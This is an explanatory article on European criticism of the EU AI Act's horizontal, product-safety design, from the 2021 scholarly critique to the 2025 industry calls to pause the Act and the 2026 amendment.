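# European criticism of the EU AI Act's horizontal design and the push to simplify it

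## How the AI Act works and why it is one law for all sectors

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), or Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in spring 2024. The Act applies one set of rules to AI in nearly every sector, and it takes its method from EU safety law for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Both choices have drawn criticism in Europe, first from legal scholars who thought the Act protected people poorly and later from companies that found it too burdensome. The EU amended the Act in 2026.

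### One law or many

A horizontal law applies the same rules to a technology in every sector. Under sectoral regulation, legislators write separate rules for each field, such as machinery, medicine or banking, and each field has its own authorities. For example, a program that ranks job applicants and one that guides a surgical robot would have to meet the same requirements on data, documentation and human oversight under a horizontal law. With sectoral regulation, employment law would cover the first and medical device law the second, and the two laws might define AI differently.

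The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposal, compared five options with a baseline of no new AI law. The Commission judged each option on cost, proportionality, fit with other EU policy, and how far it would serve four aims: safe AI that respects fundamental rights, legal certainty for investors, effective enforcement, and a single market without national barriers.

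| Option | What the EU would do | The Commission's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create a voluntary label for trustworthy AI | Little better than no law, since providers of risky systems could stay out |
| 2 | Regulate risky uses case by case, in new or revised sectoral laws | Affordable and proportionate, but only partially better than no law on all four aims |
| 3 | Pass one horizontal law with binding requirements for high-risk AI | Better than no law on all four aims, at moderate cost |
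| 3+ | Add voluntary codes of conduct for other AI to option 3 | Preferred: as option 3, with a larger gain for the single market |
| 4 | Pass one horizontal law with the same requirements for all AI | Strongest protection, but disproportionate and not cost-effective |

Option 2 was a real alternative, since the EU already had special rules for drones and trading algorithms, which the Commission cited as examples of sectoral AI regulation. But extending that approach would have taken a lot of legislation. The Commission listed nineteen product-safety laws it would have had to review. For uses that mainly affect fundamental rights, such as hiring, credit scoring or predictive policing, it would have needed either a new act for each use or a suitable sectoral law to amend. It ruled out putting these rules into data protection law, which is technology-neutral by design.

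There were several objections to separate laws for each sector. They could define AI differently and impose inconsistent duties on a system covered by more than one law. National authorities would have had no common platform and no way to investigate jointly. Passing so many laws would have taken an unpredictable and possibly very long time. Above all, people would have had no new protection where the EU had not yet legislated, and member states might have filled those gaps with national rules that split the market.

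The European Commission conceded that sectoral laws would probably limit risks more effectively than a horizontal framework in the cases they covered, because they can tailor their obligations to each use. It also expected the total cost of sectoral laws to be low. Its case for a single law therefore rested on coverage and uniformity, and in return it accepted rules that would be less tailored to each use.

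The European Union's legal authority to pass the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) also depended on uniformity. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which empowers the EU to harmonise national laws for the internal market. According to the Act's recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law, some member states had begun to explore AI rules of their own. The Act bars member states from restricting the development, sale or use of AI systems unless it explicitly allows them to.

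The Commission believed the single law would be affordable because it targeted only high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put these at 5% to 15% of all AI applications. It estimated total compliance costs of €100 million to €500 million by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, with another 2–5% for verification. In the Commission's public consultation, 42.5% of respondents supported limiting the requirements to high-risk applications and 30.6% had doubts. Businesses mostly supported the limit, while more civil society organisations opposed it than supported it.

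### Risk levels and the two routes into the high-risk class

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four levels of risk. The Act bans the practices at the top level, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. The 2024 text contained eight such bans, and the 2026 amendment added a ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. High-risk systems may enter the market only if they meet detailed requirements. Systems at the next level must meet transparency rules. For example, people must be able to tell that they are dealing with a chatbot, and deep fakes must be labelled. Systems that pose minimal or no risk carry no such obligations.

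A system's risk level depends more on its use than on its underlying technique. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification starts from the intended purpose specified by the provider. The provider is the person or organisation that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. The deployer, called the "user" in the 2021 draft, is the person or organisation that uses the system professionally.

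Two routes lead into the high-risk class, both in the European Commission's *Article 6*, the online text of the classification rule. One runs through Annex III, which covers stand-alone systems in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
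- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Within each area, only specific uses count as high-risk. The list includes software that rates a person's creditworthiness, for instance, but not software that detects financial fraud. Even a listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. The European Union gives the example of a tool that finds duplicates among a large number of applications. The provider makes this judgement itself but must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption.

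The other route is through Annex I, a list of existing EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk on this route if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires a third party to assess the product before sale. The law on medical devices requires third-party assessment for medium-risk devices as well as high-risk ones, so a device that is medium-risk under that law can contain an AI system that is high-risk under the AI Act.

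Annex I lists product laws in two sections, and how the AI Act applies to a product depends on which section its law is in. Section A contains twelve laws, on machinery, toys, recreational craft, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, personal protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and in vitro diagnostics. The AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly to these products, alongside the product's own law, so a manufacturer of lifts with an AI safety component has to comply with both.

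Section B contains eight laws on transport: cars, motorcycles, tractors, ship equipment, railways and aviation, including drones. The Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules under each of these laws, without interfering with the sector's existing authorities and procedures. The requirements do not bind manufacturers directly, so a car maker has to meet them only once they have become part of the rules for motor vehicles. This separate treatment goes back to the Commission's impact assessment, which treated most of these transport laws as "old approach" legislation, built differently from the laws in Section A. The Act was therefore never purely horizontal, since for transport it sets the aims and leaves the binding rules to sector law.

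### The New Legislative Framework, step by step

The twelve laws in Section A follow a common pattern, which the Commission also used for the AI Act. The pattern comes from the "New Approach" of the mid-1980s. The New Approach put essential requirements in legislation and technical specifications in standards, according to the *FAQs Support document for the NLF* by the industry federation Orgalim. In July 2008 the EU consolidated this method in the New Legislative Framework, its general model for product-safety law. The framework now consists of a regulation on accreditation, a regulation on market surveillance, and a decision with model provisions that the European Commission describes as a template for future product legislation.

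The model begins with legal requirements, which state the result a product must achieve and leave the technical means open. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, give deployers adequate information, and ensure human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must also run a quality management system, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. These requirements are the same for a lift component as for a program that sorts job applications.

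Harmonised standards supply the technical detail. The Commission asks the European standardisation organisations to write them. Once a reference to a standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. A provider may choose another solution, but must then show for itself that the solution meets the requirements. This approach appeals to legislators because standards can change with the technology while the law stays the same. In 2021 the Commission assumed that a large set of AI standards could be ready within three to four years, in time for the Act's application.

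A system must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements, before it is sold or put into use. Under the New Legislative Framework, the manufacturer often does this itself, but for riskier products it must use a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. The AI Act uses both forms. A company that sells software for sorting job applications checks its own system and documentation. For remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance by their face or other features, the Commission planned a third-party assessment, but a provider that had followed harmonised standards could use internal checks instead. For products in Section A, the assessor under the product's own law examines the AI requirements as part of the existing procedure, so a medical device does not need two separate assessments.

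The Commission said it relied so much on internal checks because AI regulation was at an early stage, the field was changing fast, and expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. It expected strong supervision after sale to compensate. A substantial modification of a system requires a new assessment. Because this could have been unworkable for systems that keep learning in use, the provider may describe foreseeable changes in advance, and changes within that description need no new assessment.

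Once the assessment is complete, the provider draws up a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. The mark is the provider's statement that the product complies with EU law, and it allows the product to be marketed throughout the EU. Usually, no public authority has examined the product beforehand. Providers of most Annex III systems must also register them in the EU database, where authorities and, in most cases, the public can look them up.

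Public authorities supervise mainly at the last stage, once a system is on the market. National market surveillance authorities can follow up complaints, carry out inspections, and demand documentation and, where necessary, source code. If a system breaks the rules, they can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it, and they can impose fines. For products in Section A, the authority that already supervises the product normally does this work, so manufacturers do not have to deal with a second regulator.

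The Commission had considered using this model only for safety. Providers of systems that threaten fundamental rights would then have had to document their systems and provide information about them, while the organisations using those systems would have had wider duties to manage risk. The Commission rejected this option because a system's design settles much of what makes it lawful or unlawful. It argued that the organisations using the systems were already bound by fundamental-rights law and that the legal gap concerned providers. As a result, exam-grading software goes through a procedure first devised for machines and toys.

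### General-purpose models and the original timetable

Large language models are hard to classify by intended purpose because the same model can draft a letter or assess a job application. The Commission's proposal had no separate chapter for such models. The Council and the Parliament added one on general-purpose AI models, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). These models can serve many different tasks and include OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral. The chapter regulates them by their capabilities, regardless of the sector in which they are later used. Their providers must keep technical documentation and supply information to companies that build the models into their own systems. EU-OSHA (2024), from the EU's agency for safety at work, lists among the Act's annexes the criteria for designating models "with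 systemic risk", whose providers have further duties.

Parliament and Council reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, according to European Sources Online, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its obligations were to begin in stages. The calendar dates are in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, a law firm's copy of the provision as enacted:

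- 2 February 2025: the prohibitions and the general provisions
- 2 August 2025: the rules on general-purpose AI models, together with those on governance and most penalties
- 2 August 2026: most of the remaining rules, including those for Annex III systems
- 2 August 2027: the high-risk rules for Annex I products

General-purpose models on the market before August 2025 had until 2027 to comply. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported that the Commission could penalise providers of such models only from August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) later postponed the dates for both groups of high-risk systems.

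## 2021: Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius on the product-safety model

Legal scholars began criticising the product-safety model within months of the Commission's proposal. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) compared the proposal with four decades of EU product law and found "severe weaknesses". Michael Veale taught digital rights and regulation at University College London, and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius was a professor at Radboud University in the Netherlands.

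Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius analysed the Commission's draft of April 2021, whose numbering and terms differ from the final Act's. For example, the draft listed product laws in Annex II instead of Annex I and called the deployer the "user". They already raised the problem of general-purpose models by asking who would count as the provider if someone used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to write Twitter posts.

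Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius approved of requirements that vary with risk, outright bans, and the proposed public database of high-risk systems. They also thought it defensible for the EU to prevent fragmented national rules on high-risk systems. They urged legislators to repair the Act and did not propose replacing it with separate laws for each sector.

### Private standards bodies and fundamental rights

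According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, CEN and CENELEC were arguably the most important actors in the draft, although its text never named them. They are the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation, and both are private-law bodies. The Commission planned to ask them for the harmonised standards.

These standards are voluntary, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected few providers to do without them, because the legal requirements are often too general to apply directly and following a standard is cheaper and safer. Even a provider that did not follow the relevant standards had to take them into account in its risk management. They concluded that the real rule-making would arguably occur in standardisation.

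Harmonised standards usually deal with physical safety. EU toy law, for example, has standards for trampolines and children's chemistry sets. Even these involve value judgements, since someone must decide how much risk is acceptable. Standards for the AI Act would extend such judgements to fundamental rights. Their drafters might have to decide, for instance, how much more often a hiring program may wrongly reject women than men.

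Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted that CEN and CENELEC had the experience or democratic legitimacy to make such decisions. Consumer organisations already struggled to take part in standard-setting because they lacked resources, and most communities affected by AI had no experience of it. The European Parliament had no binding veto over the standards.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also raised a constitutional problem. Since the *Meroni* judgments of 1958, EU case law has limited how far EU institutions can delegate their powers to outside bodies. The New Legislative Framework relies on standards bodies being private organisations whose work the courts do not review. But in *Fra.bo* (2012), the Court of Justice applied free-movement law to a private standards body. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius reasoned that if courts came to review such bodies as rule-makers, they might also find that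 the Commission had unlawfully delegated its rule-making to those bodies. Standards on fundamental rights would make this tension harder to ignore.

The Court of Justice came closer to this question on 5 March 2024, when it annulled the Commission's refusal to give two organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, copies of four harmonised standards. Such documents usually cost a few hundred euros each. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' case record, *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment*, describes the dispute as one over commercial interests, including intellectual property. In *Is it really all about the money*, Kanevskaia called the decision a landmark and said the Court reasoned that these standards, once incorporated in EU legislation, form part of EU law and should be available free of charge.

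On the day of the judgment, CEN and CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) stressed that the standards remained under copyright and that the Court had only found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Verfassungsblog's *The Fall of The Great Paywall for EU Harmonised Standards* (2024) conceded that the ruling's reach was ambiguous, but argued that it created a duty to publish standards proactively and cast doubt on their copyright. The case concerned access to documents, so it did not decide whether the Commission may delegate rule-making in this way. The ruling still helps the critics, because it is harder to describe a standard as voluntary private guidance once the Court treats it as part of EU law.

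The legislators kept the system. *Recital 121* (Mishcon de Reya) calls for balanced representation in standard-setting, including consumer organisations, but recitals are not binding. The draft had already allowed the Commission to write "common specifications" in place of standards. *Article 41* (European Commission) still allows this if standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns", among other grounds, but only while the Official Journal contains no reference to a standard on the same requirements and none is likely to appear within a reasonable time. When such a reference does appear, the Commission must repeal its own specifications, and the privately written standard replaces them.

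### Providers as their own assessors

Under the draft, most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems would assess those systems themselves. The justification for self-assessment in EU product law is that the manufacturer has "detailed knowledge of the design and production process". Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius contrasted this approach with the law on medicines, under which a public authority assesses a drug before it reaches the market.

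The draft discussed notified bodies at length but almost never required a provider to use one. Even for remote biometric identification, the requirement would end once harmonised standards covered such systems. Since the Commission hoped to have standards before the obligations began, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that providers might never need notified bodies designated under the AI Act.

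Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius acknowledged drawbacks to notified bodies, which are typically private certification firms. Outsiders know little about the firms' work, partly because the firms often outsource it. But they also explain rules to companies and tell regulators and standard-setters how the rules work in practice. Without them, the authorities would learn less about the law's effects.

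The final Act changed little here. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas, including employment, education and law enforcement, assess their own systems. In biometrics, a provider may do so only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise a notified body must assess the system, or a market surveillance authority if the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities. The forecast that notified bodies might never have any work depended on the standards being ready first, but they were late.

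The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment has protected people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The second condition could hold back an extension, since certification firms have little reason to build capacity for work the law does not yet require.

### Product inspectors and the people affected

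With so few checks before sale, protection would depend heavily on market surveillance authorities. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted that bodies used to inspecting products could look for undisclosed deep fakes on social networks, assess manipulative practices by any professional user, and examine how welfare offices used algorithms, as the draft required. The draft gave them these powers simply by extending the term "economic operator" in the EU's market surveillance law to include users.

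The Commission estimated that enforcing the whole Act would take between 1 and 25 extra full-time staff per member state. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called this "dangerously optimistic" and noted that the larger data protection authorities had hundreds of staff. They pointed out that the draft did not guarantee that the authorities enforcing the Act would be independent from government, as EU law requires for data protection authorities.

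People affected by AI would have no formal part in enforcement. Users would report malfunctions to providers, and providers would report risks and violations to the authorities. A rejected job applicant would have no right under the Act to complain to an authority or to sue the employer or the provider. Only those with obligations under the Act could challenge an authority's decisions, so nobody could challenge an authority for doing too little.

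Data protection law gives individuals both a right to complain and a route to court. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote that complaints had been pivotal in that field where regulators hesitated to confront powerful technology firms, and cited the *Schrems* case, which began with an Austrian's complaint about Facebook. Enforcement of data protection law was still weak, and they expected enforcement of the AI Act to be weaker. They suggested the EU's timber regulation as a possible model for the Act. Under that regulation, authorities should try to check a company when they receive "substantiated concerns" from civil society and others.

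The American law professor Margot Kaminski, who reviewed the paper for Jotwell in October 2021, wished it had said more about the missing complaint mechanism, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had treated mainly as bad regulatory design. She thought the absence of individual rights was "more shocking" for lawyers used to those in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. She also asked whether other EU laws might fill the gap.

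The legislators responded with a right to complain. Under Article 85 of the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 85*), any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in line with the EU's market surveillance law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had examined that law in 2021 and found its duties on complaints loose, since an authority may treat a complaint like any other source of information. Article 85 therefore makes it easier to be heard, but does not entitle the complainant to a decision. Its wording is the same in the consolidated Act of July 2026, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*.

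*Article 86* of the final Act also gives people a right to an explanation. If a deployer relies on an Annex III system for a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt, and EU or national law may provide further exceptions. The right applies only where other EU law does not already grant it. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, describes the Act's individual rights as limited compared with those in the GDPR.

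Consumer organisations gained more, because the Act added itself to the list of laws covered by the EU's directive on representative actions, which lets such organisations sue over infringements that harm consumers collectively. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, that change has applied since 27 July 2026.

Under the draft, deployers had to do little more about human oversight than follow the provider's instructions. Article 27 of the final Act added a requirement that some deployers assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. According to the *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025), from an Irish research centre, existing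 assessment methods have looked at a single right or a group of related rights, so deployers have little to build on. The 2026 amendment kept the duty but postponed it to December 2027.

The enforcement structure changed less. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) confirms that the final Act still treats every AI system as a "product" and every deployer as an "economic operator" for market surveillance. Article 70 now requires the national authorities to act independently and to have enough staff with expertise in fundamental rights, among other fields, but does not specify how many. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) lists these authorities' role in establishing breaches of fundamental rights as an open question. Since the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office has supervised AI systems built into very large online platforms, which relieves national product inspectors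 of some of the work furthest from their expertise.

### The cliff edge

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also argued that the Act might do more to deregulate AI than to regulate it, a conclusion they called counterintuitive. They based this on maximum harmonisation, under which EU rules bar member states from adding stricter rules in the same field. The field was very wide in this case because the draft laid down harmonised rules for the sale and use of all AI systems, and its definition of AI included statistical and logic-based techniques found in most software.

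However, the duties fell mainly on high-risk systems. For other systems, the EU would require almost nothing and might still prevent member states from requiring more. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called this drop from some rules to practically none a "cliff edge". Other New Legislative Framework laws do not typically harmonise areas where they impose no requirements.

The effect was clearest for sales of AI systems. A member state that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of systems on its market, or make them accessible to disabled people, would have had to rely on narrow treaty exceptions and get the Commission's approval.

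The draft was ambiguous about how far it harmonised rules on the use of AI, and a court might have read it as harmonising only the transparency rules. The Court of Justice had left member states some freedom through a similarly narrow reading in *Philip Morris*, a case on tobacco packaging. But the tobacco directive expressly covered only "certain aspects" of packaging and allowed stricter national rules on some points. The AI draft had no such wording for its scope as a whole.

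Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius gave the example of France, where a 2016 law and a 2017 decree require public bodies to be transparent when they use algorithms to make decisions about individuals. These rules apply whether or not the EU would class the algorithm as high-risk, so they could cover a program that calculates a tax bill. If the AI Act had harmonised every aspect of AI use, France might have had to stop applying its rules to such programs. The authors objected that the draft left this uncertain, though they did not predict that it would happen.

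The final Act reduces the problem but does not remove it. Article 1, as reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, still lays down harmonised rules for the use of AI systems in general. But the definition of AI no longer refers to a list of techniques, and member states may adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. Article 50 also preserves other transparency duties that national law imposes on deployers, which largely covers the French example. Article 50 does not help a member state that wants to restrict a low-risk system rather than make it more transparent. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act, shows no changes to the passages on harmonised use and on workers.

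The 2026 amendment narrowed the gap between high-risk and other systems in one respect. Developers often need sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to find out whether a system discriminates, but the GDPR restricts the use of such data. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that the draft made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. The amendment extended the exception, under strict conditions, to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models.

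### The case for the product-safety model

In *Commentary to the Commission's proposal for the "AI Act"*, a response from the University of Aberdeen, Cserne, Ducato and Živković, by contrast, welcomed both the horizontal approach and its basis in product-safety law. They agreed with Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius about the uncertainty over national rules, and feared that the language of markets would obscure the protection of rights in areas such as policing. Pavlidis (2026), in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, considers fundamental rights central to the final Act.

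The best defence of the model is that the AI Act does not have to protect people on its own. The European Commission's *Recital 170* states that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people whose rights an AI system harms. *AI Agents Under EU Law* counts at least ten other EU laws that may apply to a system, depending on what it does. A rejected job applicant, for example, can rely on discrimination law and data protection law.

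Those remedies often come late, and they depend on the applicant suspecting that something went wrong. Product rules make the provider examine its data and look for bias before anyone uses the system. The European Union gave a similar justification in 2026, saying that the high-risk requirements address risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and so complement the existing product laws.

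This is a good answer to the complaint that the Act contains few individual rights, provided that the other laws work in practice, but it is weaker on standards. A court hearing a discrimination claim can judge the outcome for one applicant, but long before any case arises, the harmonised standard's drafters will have decided how much bias is acceptable and providers will have designed their systems to meet the standard.

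## 2024 to autumn 2025: the Draghi report and the calls to stop the clock

After the Act was adopted, the loudest criticism came from people who thought it demanded too much. They mainly cited a report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, which the Commission published on 9 September 2024. Draghi wanted to explain why the EU's economy was falling behind that of the United States. Only a small part of his report concerns the AI Act, and it also covers energy, defence and medicines.

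### The AI Act in Draghi's 2024 report

In Part A of *The Draghi report* (European Commission, 2024), Draghi counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and over 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. He wrote that many EU laws prescribe business practices in advance to prevent possible harm. His example was the AI Act's extra requirements for general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, a threshold that some leading models already exceeded. He argued that only larger companies, often from outside the EU, could afford to comply with so many rules, and that young technology firms might stay away from the EU.

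The count of laws covers far more than AI. The Centre for European Reform cites a similar count, by the think tank Bruegel, that includes laws on cybersecurity, e-commerce and data. The computing threshold is part of the rules on general-purpose models, so Draghi's example has little to do with the product-safety approach or the high-risk rules.

Draghi addressed the Act's design more directly in Part B of the European Union's *The future of European competitiveness* (2024). He called the ambitions of the GDPR and the AI Act "commendable" but warned that overlaps and inconsistencies between them could hold back European developers. He saw an "unavoidable trade-off" between stronger upfront safeguards and lighter rules that encourage investment. He recommended simpler rules for small companies, a fast review of the main AI laws about every three years, and harmonised regulatory sandboxes,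 in which companies test new products under an authority's supervision. He did not ask the EU to repeal or postpone the Act.

Draghi also recommended a change to EU law in general that would have affected the horizontal design more. When two EU laws conflict, courts decide case by case whether the more specific one prevails. Draghi wanted the sectoral or more specific law to prevail automatically. Medical device law, for example, would then override the AI Act wherever the two were incompatible. The change would not help a manufacturer that has to document the same thing twice, because duplicate requirements do not conflict.

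### The letters of July 2025

To "stop the clock" on a law means postponing the date when obligations already enacted start to apply. The EU had done this for companies' sustainability duties. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Polish government suggested to the Council in 2025 that the EU could delay enforcement of the AI Act in the same way. On 1 July, MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025) reported that technology executives, founders and investors had called for a pause until the law was clear.

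On 3 July, the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies led by the investment firm General Catalyst, published another letter, with better-known signatories. SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025) reported that 44 chief executives had signed, The Sun's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* 46, and Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* "nearly 50". The list in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* has 50 entries, four of which are associations or initiatives, which probably explains the count of 46. Eight more signatories joined later, for a total of 58.

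The signatories include Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Mistral, Philips and TotalEnergies. Alphabet and Meta did not sign. Siemens Energy signed, but Siemens, a separate company, did not. *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*, by Kroet and Genovese, mistakenly lists Siemens as a signatory.

The executives asked the Commission to propose a two-year pause on the duties for general-purpose models, due to take effect a month later, and those for high-risk systems, due from August 2026. They accepted that AI needed regulation but argued that companies could not prepare properly while standards, guidelines and the code of practice for general-purpose models were unfinished. They also wanted the EU to use the two years to simplify its digital rules, which they called "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex".

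The Act would affect the signatories in different ways. Mistral provides general-purpose models, so it would have duties within weeks. Airbus and Mercedes-Benz make aircraft and cars, which fall under Section B of Annex I, so the high-risk rules would not have applied directly to their products. But the rules would have applied to them as employers if they used AI in hiring.

The Commission refused the next day. According to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that "there is no stop the clock, there is no grace period" and that there would be no pause, citing the legal deadlines. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had said she would decide by the end of August whether to pause the Act if standards and guidelines were not ready, RCR Wireless reported. The duties for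 general-purpose models began on 2 August as planned, but the Commission changed course on the high-risk rules in November.

Opponents of a delay wrote to the Commission on 9 July. According to EDRi's *Open letter* (2025), 52 experts, academics and organisations backed the text, including EDRi itself, a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) argues that reopening the law would undermine legal certainty, and asks the Commission to concentrate on enforcing it. It also objects that industry, which had a leading part in writing the standards, was using their lateness as a reason for delay. Kroet and Genovese quote another passage, which warns against deregulation without "credible evidence" that it is necessary or effective.

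### Why the standards were late

The companies were right that the standards were missing. In May 2023, the Commission had asked for them by 30 April 2025. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21, which missed the deadline. *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a Council of the EU presentation for national officials, shows that the committee was still developing them later that year.

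Without standards, a provider has to work out for itself what the Act's general terms require. For example, the Act calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so the provider would have to choose a measure and a threshold and defend both to an authority. Providers of biometric systems would also have to use outside assessors. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI, called harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance. Kilian later signed the July letter for the German AI Association.

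Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, gives several reasons for the delay. The standards were complex, the timetable was tight from the start, and the standards bodies had limited resources. JTC 21 was one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory and had to reach consensus. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international work that the committee could adopt. The Commission made the work harder by requesting standards a year before the Act was final, and it had to amend the request in 2025.

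Some of this supports Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, who doubted in 2021 that standards bodies had the experience to deal with fundamental rights. But they also complained that too few outsiders took part in standard-setting, and wider participation slows consensus.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group, drawn from experts already active in the work, to finish six of the most delayed drafts. This may have saved time, but it left fewer people drafting those texts.

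In May 2026, the European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave 2026 as the expected year for the first harmonised standards. In August, CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* was still a draft. The Commission must review each finished standard before it can give providers a presumption of conformity. Completion was planned for the end of 2026, so providers had little reason to expect a full set of standards carrying that presumption before 2027.

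Industry's best argument for postponing the high-risk rules was that the standards were late, which holds whatever one thinks of the Act's overall cost. EDRi's reply is fair when applied to large companies that helped write the standards, but a start-up that took no part needs them just as much. But the argument supports a delay only until the standards exist, and a fixed two years could be too long or too short. The European AI Forum (EAIF), another signatory of the July letter, asked for a delay of at least 12 to 24 months in its *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025). It also proposed giving companies early access to near-final drafts of the standards, which would have helped them prepare without changing the law.

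### Draghi's speech of September 2025

On 16 September 2025, a year after his report, Draghi spoke in Brussels about the EU's progress. In *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, Draghi (2025) said that the Act's first rules, including the bans, had "landed without major complications", and that codes of practice and the Commission's guidelines had clarified what developers had to do. He therefore did not object to the rules on general-purpose models that the July signatories had wanted to postpone.

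Draghi wanted to pause the next stage, on high-risk systems in areas such as critical infrastructure and health, "until we better understand the drawbacks", but he gave no end date. A pause would not reveal much by itself, since nobody can observe the effects of rules that do not apply. The EU would have had to learn about the drawbacks in some other way, for example through the sandboxes he had recommended in 2024.

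Draghi also said enforcement should rest on "ex post assessment", with authorities judging models by their real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks. This would change the Act more than a pause would, because the Act's product-safety approach relies on providers' checks before sale.

Assessment after the fact avoids the cost of advance checks on harmless systems. It works well where harm is visible and someone can put it right, but less well for hidden harm such as discrimination in hiring. It would also depend on the market surveillance authorities, whose staffing and expertise Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had already doubted. In September 2025, according to Kroet and Genovese, it was still unclear in most member states which authority would supervise companies under the Act.

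### The evidence on the Act's burden

Draghi's figures show that Europe lags in AI, but not that the AI Act is the reason. By his count, the United States produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, China 15 and the EU three. The Act's first obligations began only in February 2025, and the high-risk rules did not yet apply when he spoke. The gap is also older than the Act. Draghi's 2024 report for the European Union put the American share of foundation models developed since 2017 at 73%. It estimated 2023 venture capital investment in AI at $68 billion in the United States and $8 billion in the EU, and listed scarce capital, a shortage of skilled people and a fragmented market as causes.

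A law can discourage investment before it applies if companies expect it to be costly. In *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, Zach Meyers (2025) of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a Brussels think tank, wrote that technology firms appear to have occasionally slowed or paused the release of AI features in Europe, at least partly because of the Act. This is some sign of that effect and a reason to take companies' worries seriously, but it gives little indication of how much investment Europe has lost.

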